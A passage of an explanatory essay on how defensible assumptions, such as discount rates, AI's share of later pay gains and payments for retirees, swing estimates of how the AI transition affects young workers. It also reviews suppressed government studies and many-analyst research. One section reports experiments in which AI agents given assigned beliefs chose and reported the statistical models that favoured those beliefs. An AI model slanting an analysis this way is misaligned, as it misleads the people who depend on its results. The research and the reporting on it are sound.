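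Testing one assumption at a time can therefore make a result look more robust than it is. At 2%, she is still $8,200 ahead if 20% of the later gains would have come without AI; it would take 35% to wipe out her gain. She is also $8,200 ahead if she instead pays $400 a year for retirees, below the break-even payment of $701. If both are true, she loses $2,800.

*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) offers a way to handle this for studies of cause and effect. It starts from a conclusion, such as "the effect is positive", and finds the weakest combinations of assumptions that still support it. With two assumptions, the combinations form a curve. In her account, at 2%, the curve is a straight line:

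lowest share caused by AI = 65% + 5 points for each $100 of yearly payment

If she pays $200 a year, AI must have caused 75% of the later gains for her to come out ahead. That share rises to 85% if she pays $400 and 95% if she pays $600.

### Reaching either sign

Two analysts could agree on her early loss, agree on a 2% discount rate and still disagree about whether AI has helped her.

One analyst credits AI with all the later gains, reasoning that older sources of growth were running out. The analyst leaves out payments for retirees, because the public debt would have been larger without AI, and includes the inheritance, because older people own most shares. The result is +$52,300.

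The other analyst credits AI with half the later gains, because pay usually rises even without AI. She includes the payments, because payroll tax revenue falls when income shifts from wages to profits, and she leaves out the inheritance, because most parents own few shares. The result is −$35,700.

They end up $88,000 apart, and there is a reasonable argument for every step. Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, uses the term "dueling certitudes" for contradictory predictions that are each stated confidently and without a range. The full set of combinations follows.

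| Later gains caused by AI | Pays for retirees | Inherits $60,000 | Result at 2% | Result at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | No | +$19,200 | −$2,600 |
| Half | No | No | −$8,400 | −$16,700 |
| All | Yes | No | −$8,200 | −$19,700 |
| Half | Yes | No | −$35,700 | −$33,900 |
| All | No | Yes | +$52,300 | +$11,300 |
| Half | No | Yes | +$24,800 | −$2,800 |
| All | Yes | Yes | +$25,000 | −$5,900 |
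| Half | Yes | Yes | −$2,600 | −$20,000 |

She gains in five of the sixteen cases, but that doesn't make a gain unlikely, because the count depends on which cases the analyst chose to list. If the second column used 3% instead of 5%, she would gain in eight.

A higher discount rate doesn't always make the result worse, either. In the fourth row she loses slightly less at 5% than at 2%, because nearly all the money is an early loss and a higher rate reduces its present value.

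### Facts, forecasts and values

The two analysts could settle some of their differences with data. Others depend on events that haven't happened yet, or on what people think is fair. Most of the assumptions involve more than one of these.

| Assumption | Facts | Forecasts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss | Pay and hiring of people now in their twenties | How long the loss lasts | |
| Later gains | | Future pay, with and without AI | |
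| Discount rate | Bond yields, what young people pay to borrow | Growth of consumption | Weight on later lives and on richer people |
| Payments for retirees | Present law and debt | What legislatures will do | Who ought to pay |
| Inheritance | What parents own now | Share prices, care costs, length of life | Whether a family gift makes up for lost pay |

The early loss is the easiest part to measure, but the value of measuring it better depends on the discount rate. At 5%, her result changes sign if the true loss is $3,667 a year instead of $4,000, a difference of 8%. Payroll studies are far less precise than that. At 2%, the loss would have to be 53% larger than assumed to change the sign, so the analysts would do better to spend their time on the later gains.

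Researchers will be able to replace some of the forecasts with observed data, but only slowly. Even if everything goes as in the first case, her running total at 2% stays negative until year 28, when she is in her early fifties. Nobody will ever observe what she would have earned without AI. Researchers can only estimate it from people or places that AI reached later, and AI may have affected those too.

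Knowing more about AI itself may not help much either. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast it would arrive. Two people can see the same new model released and still disagree about wages in 2050.

The discount rate mixes all three. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, built one for the British government from the Ramsey rule with an added term for rare economic disasters:

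0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

The first 0.5% is pure time preference and the 1.25 is the weight on inequality. Both are largely value judgements, while the 1.5% is a growth forecast. They checked the answer against real yields on British government bonds, which were between 1.7% and 2.2% in June 2026, and settled on 2%. They then added 1% for risk to reach 3%. The government adopted 3% as its main rate this autumn, down from 3.5%, according to University of York (2026). The change raises her result from +$5,800 to +$9,600 at a flat rate.

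Freeman and Groom also give a plausible range for each part of the rate. Before the allowance for risk, the low ends add up to 0% and the high ends to 3.1%. Adding 1% for risk makes the range 1.0% to 4.1%, which is below her break-even rate of 4.5% in the first case, so people who disagree about values within these ranges should agree that she gains. The top reaches 5.0% only with Freeman and Groom's 1.9% estimate of the risk premium implied by private investors' returns. If AI caused only half of her later gains, the break-even rate is 0.6%, which is below the range with 1% for risk, so the same people should agree that she loses. In that case, their values could decide the sign only without the allowance for risk, when the range is 0% to 3.1%.

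### A fair table

A fair table would start with the undiscounted amounts in the years they arrive and show the counterparty for each one.

| Line | Years | Amount | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower pay while junior jobs are scarce | 1–10 | −$4,000 a year | Partly employers and their customers |
| Higher pay later that AI caused | 11–40 | +$1,500 to +$3,000 a year | Nobody has to lose |
| Payments for retirees that AI caused | 1–40 | $0 to −$1,000 a year | Retirees, who receive the money |
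| Inherited AI stock gains | 30 | $0 to +$60,000 | Parents, who don't spend the money |

The last column matters when this account is combined with others. Her payments for retirees are a gain in their accounts, so an analyst who counts her loss but omits their gain makes AI look worse for the country than it is. Counting the $60,000 in full for both her and her parents makes AI look too good.

Alongside these amounts, readers need the break-even values and the results at more than one discount rate. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British guide to appraising public projects, sets a similar minimum, under which officials should test the main assumptions, calculate switching values for their preferred option, and report both with their results.

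Freeman and Groom recommend that officials stop testing alternative discount rates, because a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. For projects that affect several generations, they would also publish the undiscounted amounts year by year so that people can discuss fairness separately. A single rate helps a ministry compare a hospital with a railway, and it stops officials from choosing a rate that suits their project. It works less well for an AI transition, because no single authority decides how to judge one. For projects large enough to change the economy's growth, Freeman and Groom want a fuller welfare analysis without a standard rate.

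Manski prefers a range. In work on climate policy with Stephen DeCanio and Alan Sanstad, he let the discount rate lie anywhere in an interval covering the rates other researchers had used, because their disagreement was partly about values. For her account, an interval from 2% to 5% gives a first-case result between −$2,600 and +$19,200. Printing that range next to the 4.5% break-even rate lets readers see which rates give her a loss and judge whether those rates are reasonable.

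## How motivated analysts use these choices, and what restrains them

Motivated analysis means choosing among defensible assumptions because of the result they give. Many people who write about AI would like a particular answer, and an analyst who publishes the full range of results gives up the chance to pick one. An honest analyst could choose the same assumptions for different reasons, and readers can't observe an analyst's reasons directly.

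One sign of a motivated analyst is that all their choices favour the same answer. Each of the two analysts who disagreed about the 25-year-old made three choices that all pushed the estimate in one direction. If each choice were a coin toss, that would happen one time in four, so it proves nothing. With ten choices, it would happen about once in 500. But an analyst's choices aren't independent, because one belief can settle several of them. Someone who thinks older sources of growth were running out will credit AI with more of the later pay rises, and will also expect public debt to be worse without AI. One-sided choices look more suspicious when the reasons for them conflict, as when an analyst assumes fast growth to estimate young people's future pay and slow growth to discount it.

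Dated versions can show whether an analyst changed the method after seeing the results, but the change may be an improvement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues changed their method between versions but used the new method to recalculate the figure for an earlier date, so readers can compare 15% with 19%. Comparing the headline figures, 13% and 19%, would overstate the trend by half.

Withholding a finished result is stronger evidence of motivated analysis. But outsiders can use this evidence only if they learn that the result exists, and officials also leave out sound work for ordinary reasons.

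### Moves open to each side

Promoters of AI can cite the largest numbers by counting stock gains. American households' shareholdings rose by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. If dividends justify half of that rise and households trade only with one another, households as a group gained only about $5.4 trillion.

A promoter can also credit AI with growth that had other causes. If the rise in US productivity growth since 2022 lasts, it would cut the ten-year deficit by about $3.3 trillion, but Philip Luck found no sign that AI caused the rise.

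An opponent can make equally easy choices. The table compares the five, using American data in the first three rows and the invented accountancy firm and wage path from earlier sections in the last two.

| Move | Used by | Figure on its own | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count share gains and ignore buyers | Promoter | +$10.7 trillion | Only +$5.4 trillion, if dividends justify half |
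| Credit AI with all the faster growth | Promoter | $3.3 trillion off the deficit | $0.8 trillion, if AI caused a quarter |
| Read exposure as loss | Opponent | 57% of young workers are in highly exposed jobs | Employment in their age group fell 1.9% |
| Leave out lower prices | Opponent | −$128,000 for staff | +$196,200 for clients |
| Leave out later entrants | Opponent | −7.9% of remaining pay at age 55 | +7.8% at age 5 |

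Exposure scores that come from language models also depend on the choice of model and prompt, which few readers see. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that when language models label data, the way the researcher sets up the model can change a finding from significant to non-significant. An analyst could try several models and keep the scores that make the jobs of interest look most or least threatened.

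Published figures on AI depend on similar choices, whatever the motives behind them. The Brazilian study that two companies commissioned counts 12,560 "direct and indirect" jobs during a data centre's construction. If half of those people would have been working anyway, construction raises employment by 6,280. The study also gives the far smaller number of permanent jobs, which someone trying to mislead would probably have left out.

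Dynan and colleagues list how much each channel contributes to their 39-point fall in federal debt, so a critic can work out that the fall shrinks to about 7 points if spending and revenue keep pace with GDP. Funding, such as the electricity industry's support for EPRI, is a good reason to check an assumption, but it doesn't show why a researcher made it.

### Generational accounts in the 1990s

American governments of both parties have dropped analyses of this kind from official documents. OMB, the White House budget office, published an experimental chapter of generational accounts for three years, under George H. W. Bush and then Bill Clinton, and then stopped. The official reason, given in *Generational Accounting* (1998), a staff paper of the President's Commission to Study Capital Budgeting, was that OMB found year-by-year budget projections more illuminating. CBO had also advised against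 including the accounts in its regular budget outlook, saying they belong to "the realm of analysis, not accounting".

Kotlikoff, one of the method's inventors, and Sachs (2003) wrote in a newspaper article, *An Economic ‘Menu of Pain’*, that Clinton's "political watchdogs" had overruled OMB and pulled the analysis. They named no source and dated the episode to the budget for fiscal year 1992, which came out before Clinton took office.

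The estimates are consistent with either explanation. In early 1994, when the chapter last appeared, the estimated lifetime net tax rate for future generations was 82%, a figure that could embarrass a government. By 1998 the estimate had dropped to 49%, so an administration looking for good news could have brought the chapter back. The 49% also depended on the inventors' usual rule for closing the fiscal gap, under which people already alive pay nothing extra. If they paid a share too, newborns and future generations would both face a rate of 32%.

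### The 2003 study of the long-run deficit

Paul O'Neill, Treasury secretary under George W. Bush, asked the economists Jagadeesh Gokhale and Kent Smetters to estimate how far all future federal revenue would fall short of all future spending. They estimated a gap of about $44 trillion in present value. The study did not appear in the budget of February 2003. By then, O'Neill had lost his job and the White House was campaigning for a tax cut.

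Kotlikoff and Sachs wrote that the government had "yanked" the study from the budget after O'Neill's departure. Gokhale told the Financial Times that he had understood it "was slated to appear" (Despeignes 2003, *Report Warns of Chronic U.S. Budget Deficits*). An administration official called it a think-piece for internal discussion, one of many cut every year. The columnist Burns writes in *The $43 Trillion Surprise* that he was with Kotlikoff when a caller told him of the deletion. Burns later asked Gokhale why it had happened, and Gokhale would only suggest that the figures had surprised the new Treasury secretary.

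The defence was that nobody had suppressed the study, and both economists said so too, according to National Review (2003). Smetters had given the figure to Congress in March, and the American Enterprise Institute had held a conference on the study in May and put it online. The magazine also pointed to a budget chapter, *The Real Fiscal Danger*, which warned of a shortfall of nearly $18 trillion in Social Security and Medicare.

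That chapter did include much of the bad news, but it looked only 75 years ahead, and about two-thirds of the $44 trillion arises after that. The budget showed that payroll tax would have to rise from 15.3% to 22.4% of wages, a 46% increase. According to Kotlikoff and Sachs, the increase in the omitted study was 95%. National Review noted that a 75-year horizon also makes private Social Security accounts look more expensive, because much of the saving from them comes later. Someone who favoured those accounts therefore had a reason to want the longer horizon.

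The two sides even drew opposite conclusions about the tax cuts from the same study. Kotlikoff and Sachs compared the gap with and without Bush's first tax cut and the one he was proposing, and attributed about a sixth of the gap, some $7 trillion, to the two cuts. National Review attributed almost none of it to tax cuts, because the budget was roughly in balance outside Social Security and Medicare. It assigned the shortfall to the programmes whose own revenue doesn't cover their benefits. But without the tax cuts, the rest of the budget would have had a surplus that could help pay for Medicare, so $7 trillion is the better estimate of what the cuts would cost.

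Labour statistics had a similar history. According to Slate, the first Bush administration dropped one set in 1992, during a period of job losses, and Clinton revived it. The second Bush administration dropped it again, citing budget cuts, and restored it after the Washington Post noticed.

### The 2017 paper on who bears the corporate tax

In 2012, four economists in the Treasury's Office of Tax Analysis estimated that workers bear 18% of the corporate tax and owners of capital 82%. In September 2017, while the Trump administration was arguing for a lower corporate tax rate, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Treasury had removed their paper from its website. A Treasury spokeswoman called it "a dated staff analysis from the previous administration" that no longer reflected the department's thinking (The Fiscal Times, *Treasury Pulls a Paper That Contradicts Mnuchin’s Corporate Tax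 Argument*, 2017). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, accused the department of "burying research" (Fox News, *Treasury defends removing paper at odds with Mnuchin's tax analysis*).

Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin put the workers' share at 70%. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Corporate Tax Cuts Skew to Shareholders and CEOs, Not Workers*, that figure came mainly from a study whose methods other researchers doubted, and from a model that supported it only under its most generous assumptions. Official estimators put the share at a quarter or less.

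The choice also affects how much each age group gains. If retired people own 40% of capital and earn no wages, a $100 corporate tax cut gives them about $33 under the 2012 estimate and $12 under Mnuchin's.

Senators asked the Treasury's inspector general to investigate. Delmar (2018), in *Requests for Inquiry Re Analysis of Tax Reform Bill*, recorded conflicting accounts. Austin Frerick, an economist who left the office in May 2017 to run for Congress as a Democrat, had told the New York Times that political appointees pressed for the paper's removal and that the office's director, James Mackie, was angry about it. Mackie replied that Frerick had left before the paper came down and had no first-hand knowledge, and that he himself was under no pressure to post or not post anything. Delmar found nothing improper in how the Treasury had handled the tax bill, and reached no separate conclusion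 about why the paper came down.

The inquiry also covered the Treasury's claim that the tax bill would raise revenue. The Treasury started with a loss of $1.5 trillion over ten years and added $1.8 trillion from faster growth, for a gain of $0.3 trillion. The $1.8 trillion assumed that the economy would grow 2.9% a year instead of 2.2%. The table repeats the calculation with other growth assumptions and with a current-policy baseline, which assumes that Congress renews expiring tax breaks.

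| Extra revenue from growth, over ten years | Against current law | Against current policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.5 trillion | −$1.0 trillion |
| Joint Committee on Taxation's estimate, $0.4 trillion | −$1.1 trillion | −$0.6 trillion |
| Growth 0.35 points higher, $1.0 trillion | −$0.5 trillion | $0 |
| Growth 0.7 points higher, $1.8 trillion | +$0.3 trillion | +$0.8 trillion |

The Treasury expected about half of the extra growth to come from corporate tax changes. The rest included the effects of deregulation, infrastructure and welfare reform, which were not in the bill. Delmar asked Mackie whether his office's research supported growth of 2.9%. Mackie declined to give a substantive answer, but he confirmed the revenue figure "conditional on" the growth. Crediting the bill with growth from other policies is the same step as crediting AI with growth from other sources, and here it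 changes the sign of the result.

### Seventy-three teams and one question

Analysts can disagree widely even without a motive to favor one result. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data. Each team tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A review of research reforms, *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, concludes from this study that agreement can stay low even when researchers are trying hard to be accurate.

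Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were answering different questions. They could choose between two main measures of immigration and six of policy support, from health care to housing, so a team studying pensions and another studying housing might both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, reply that they meant to imitate a common situation in social science, in which a researcher has a loose hypothesis and data that seem to fit it. Questions about how AI affects different generations are at least as loose. One study can measure how young people fare by their employment and another by their wealth, and both may be correct.

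In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) tested whether the results of 158 researchers in 71 teams were linked to their views on immigration policy, which the organisers had asked about beforehand. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support for social programmes, while teams that opposed it tended to find that it lowered it. In an earlier version covering 1,253 statistical models, Borjas and Breznau also reported that other participants gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

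The link with ideology may not be real. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the published numbers and traced them to a coding error that had excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. The association was not robust once they corrected the error. A blog post on the dispute, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, adds that such bias may still exist, but that the original study failed to document it. The original finding that 73 teams' results can vary widely without anyone steering them still stands.

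### AI agents with assigned beliefs

Researchers can assign political beliefs to AI agents, which they can't do with people. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short paragraph stating a belief, for example that immigration erodes support for welfare. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and didn't tell any agent to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and picked one to report. The experiment used 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs on four questions, which produced 160 reports.

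On the immigration question, the two groups of agents differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points, in their estimates of how much welfare support changes with each one-point rise in the immigrant share. Miao and colleagues call this 72% of the gap between human teams, but the human gap comes from the Borjas and Breznau data that Auspurg and Brüderl dispute. The agents' gap does not depend on those data. It was still 0.008 after the researchers shuffled the agents' data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare.

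The gap built up gradually. In the first round both groups got almost the same results but interpreted them differently. When a simple model gave small negative estimates, an anti-immigration agent treated them as the finding, while a pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted them and set out to control for those differences. A competent statistician could defend either reaction. The agents then widened the gap further by reporting models that supported their assigned beliefs more than their average model did.

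Searching through 100 models gives a motivated analyst plenty of room to pick a favorable result. If 100 models gave independent estimates of an effect that is zero, the largest would on average be about 2.5 standard errors above zero, which is significant by most journals' standards. Estimates from models fitted to the same data are not independent, so the real advantage from searching is smaller. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

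Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses on three datasets, using four language models. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for models that supported it. The share of agents declaring the hypothesis supported differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The difference was modest when the researchers changed only whether they called the hypothesis plausible or implausible. Miao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a stated belief was enough to shift the results. Their agents had to fit 100 models and choose one, which probably gave a belief more chances to affect the result.

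The two experiments also suggest that reviewers catch a slanted search more easily when they see the full record of the analysis. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, an AI auditor read each agent's full record, including its code. It rejected 57% of the runs by agents most strongly encouraged to find support, and 23% of the runs by neutral agents. The reviewers in the other experiment saw only a summary, about as much as a journal's readers see. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, with no significant difference between opposing beliefs, and a majority of human reviewers with PhD-level training passed 31 of 40 reports. The agents' instructions also differed between the experiments, so the comparison is rough, but a reader who sees only the finished analysis can't easily tell how its author chose it.

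### Fixing the method in advance

Preregistration means publishing a study's question, data source and method before seeing the results. It suits data that don't exist yet. A researcher could publish analysis code today and run it unchanged on next year's payroll records.

The evidence suggests that a plan has to be very specific. Bertran and colleagues told every agent which quantity to estimate, and the estimates in one dataset still ran from negative to positive. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps between beliefs after fixing the quantity in advance. The plan also has to specify who is in the sample, which other factors to control for and which model to fit. It must still allow openly reported changes, because a method can turn out to work badly, as the within-firm comparison did in the payroll study.

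An analyst can cheat at preregistration by looking at the data before writing the plan, or by filing several plans and publishing the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers who use language models register their analysis for a model that is not yet available, so that nobody can have tuned the prompts to it.

Preregistration restrains analysts much less in a lifetime account, because they often know which way an assumption will move the result before calculating anything. Registering a 5% discount rate for the 25-year-old's account would show only that the analyst had not tried 2% first.

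### Printing every reasonable result

A specification curve orders the results of all the reasonable analyses from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one. Miao and colleagues built one from 4,392 of their agents' models that had passed review. About 71% of them showed a negative effect of immigration on welfare support. The most influential choice was how to measure immigration, with the number of immigrants living in a country favouring negative results and the number arriving favouring positive ones. The range that held the middle 95% of estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average model's margin of error, so a reader who saw only one model and its margin of error would badly underestimate the uncertainty.

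They also propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is, the m-value:

m = 2 × the share of analyses that lie at least as far out on the same side

A low value means that few reasonable analyses would have given such an extreme result. Of the results the human teams reported, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' distribution, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also partly reflect differences between people and agents, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent tried.

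The m-value is easy to calculate for the account of the 25-year-old, but an analyst can easily game it by adding cases to the list. Her sixteen results ran from −$35,700 to +$52,300. The analyst who reported +$52,300 had picked the highest of the sixteen, so m is 2 × 1/16, or 0.125. If the analyst adds ten more cases, identical except for inheritances between $65,000 and $110,000, all ten come out above $52,300. Eleven of 26 results are then at least that high, so m rises to 0.85 and the reported result looks ordinary. Anyone who publishes a curve therefore has to justify the list of analyses as well as each analysis on it, preferably with critics adding cases of their own.

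AI agents make this cheaper for critics too. The reference set for the immigration question cost about $100. But the organiser can shift the distribution of results by changing the prompts and beliefs they give the agents.

### Break-even values and official scenarios

Break-even values let readers judge an assumption without accepting the analyst's choice. For the 2017 tax bill, interpolating between the Treasury's figures gives a break-even of about 0.57 percentage points of extra growth a year. Most economists could have formed a view on that figure without a model. The Joint Committee on Taxation's revenue estimate implied far less extra growth.

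An analyst can still move the break-even value by changing other assumptions, such as the baseline. Measured against current policy, the tax bill needed only about 0.35 points to break even. Both this number and the higher one are correct, but an advocate who published only the lower one would make the bill look much safer. A break-even value should therefore be reported with its baseline and other assumptions, and with the value under at least one rival baseline.

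Standard official scenarios take these choices away from individual analysts, but the officials who write them may have an interest in the result. For example, the 2.9% growth rate came from the president's budget and was higher than the projections of both CBO and private forecasters. Official discount rates have also changed with administrations. A scenario from a body that does not propose policy, such as CBO, is a better standard, though it can become outdated. Someone who wants AI's effect on the budget to look small can cite CBO's assumption of 0.1 points a year, which is close to estimates made for the chatbots of 2023.

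### Opponents, open code and surviving copies

Opponents who work together can settle facts that neither side would accept from the other. The two analysts who disagreed about the 25-year-old could write a joint paper listing the three choices that divide them and the evidence that would change each one's mind. The immigration dispute achieved only part of this. Auspurg and Brüderl worked separately from the researchers they criticised, but Breznau and Rinke accepted some of Engzell's points about measurement in a published reply.

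Partners can also choose a weak or friendly opponent, or settle on a compromise. The midpoint between +$52,300 and −$35,700 is +$8,300, which neither analyst believes and none of the sixteen combinations produces. If the dispute is about who should balance the budget, the partners may also agree to leave the bill to people not yet born.

Of these restraints, open code and data have the clearest success. They let Auspurg and Brüderl rerun the analysis, get the same numbers and then find the 80 missing data points, which a reader of the article alone would have had little chance of finding. But researchers usually publish code only for the analysis they kept. Logs of every statistical model tried, like those kept by both teams running AI agents, would fill that gap, provided that analysts can't do trial runs outside the log. Payroll records are also hard to share, because employers and payroll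 firms rarely let outsiders see individual workers' pay.

Copies outside the government have limited the damage when officials drop an analysis. The Internet Archive had captured the 2012 Treasury paper as late as 20 May 2017, according to Free Government Information (2017). Smetters and Gokhale kept working on their estimates after 2003, and *United States Federal Indebtedness and Fiscal Policy Trade‐Offs* (Gokhale and Smetters, 2025) puts the shortfall at $162.6 trillion, about six times the debt held by the public. But outsiders can preserve only work that reaches them. A company that studies how AI has changed its own hiring and pay by age usually has no duty to publish the results, and if it drops the study, outsiders may never know it existed.
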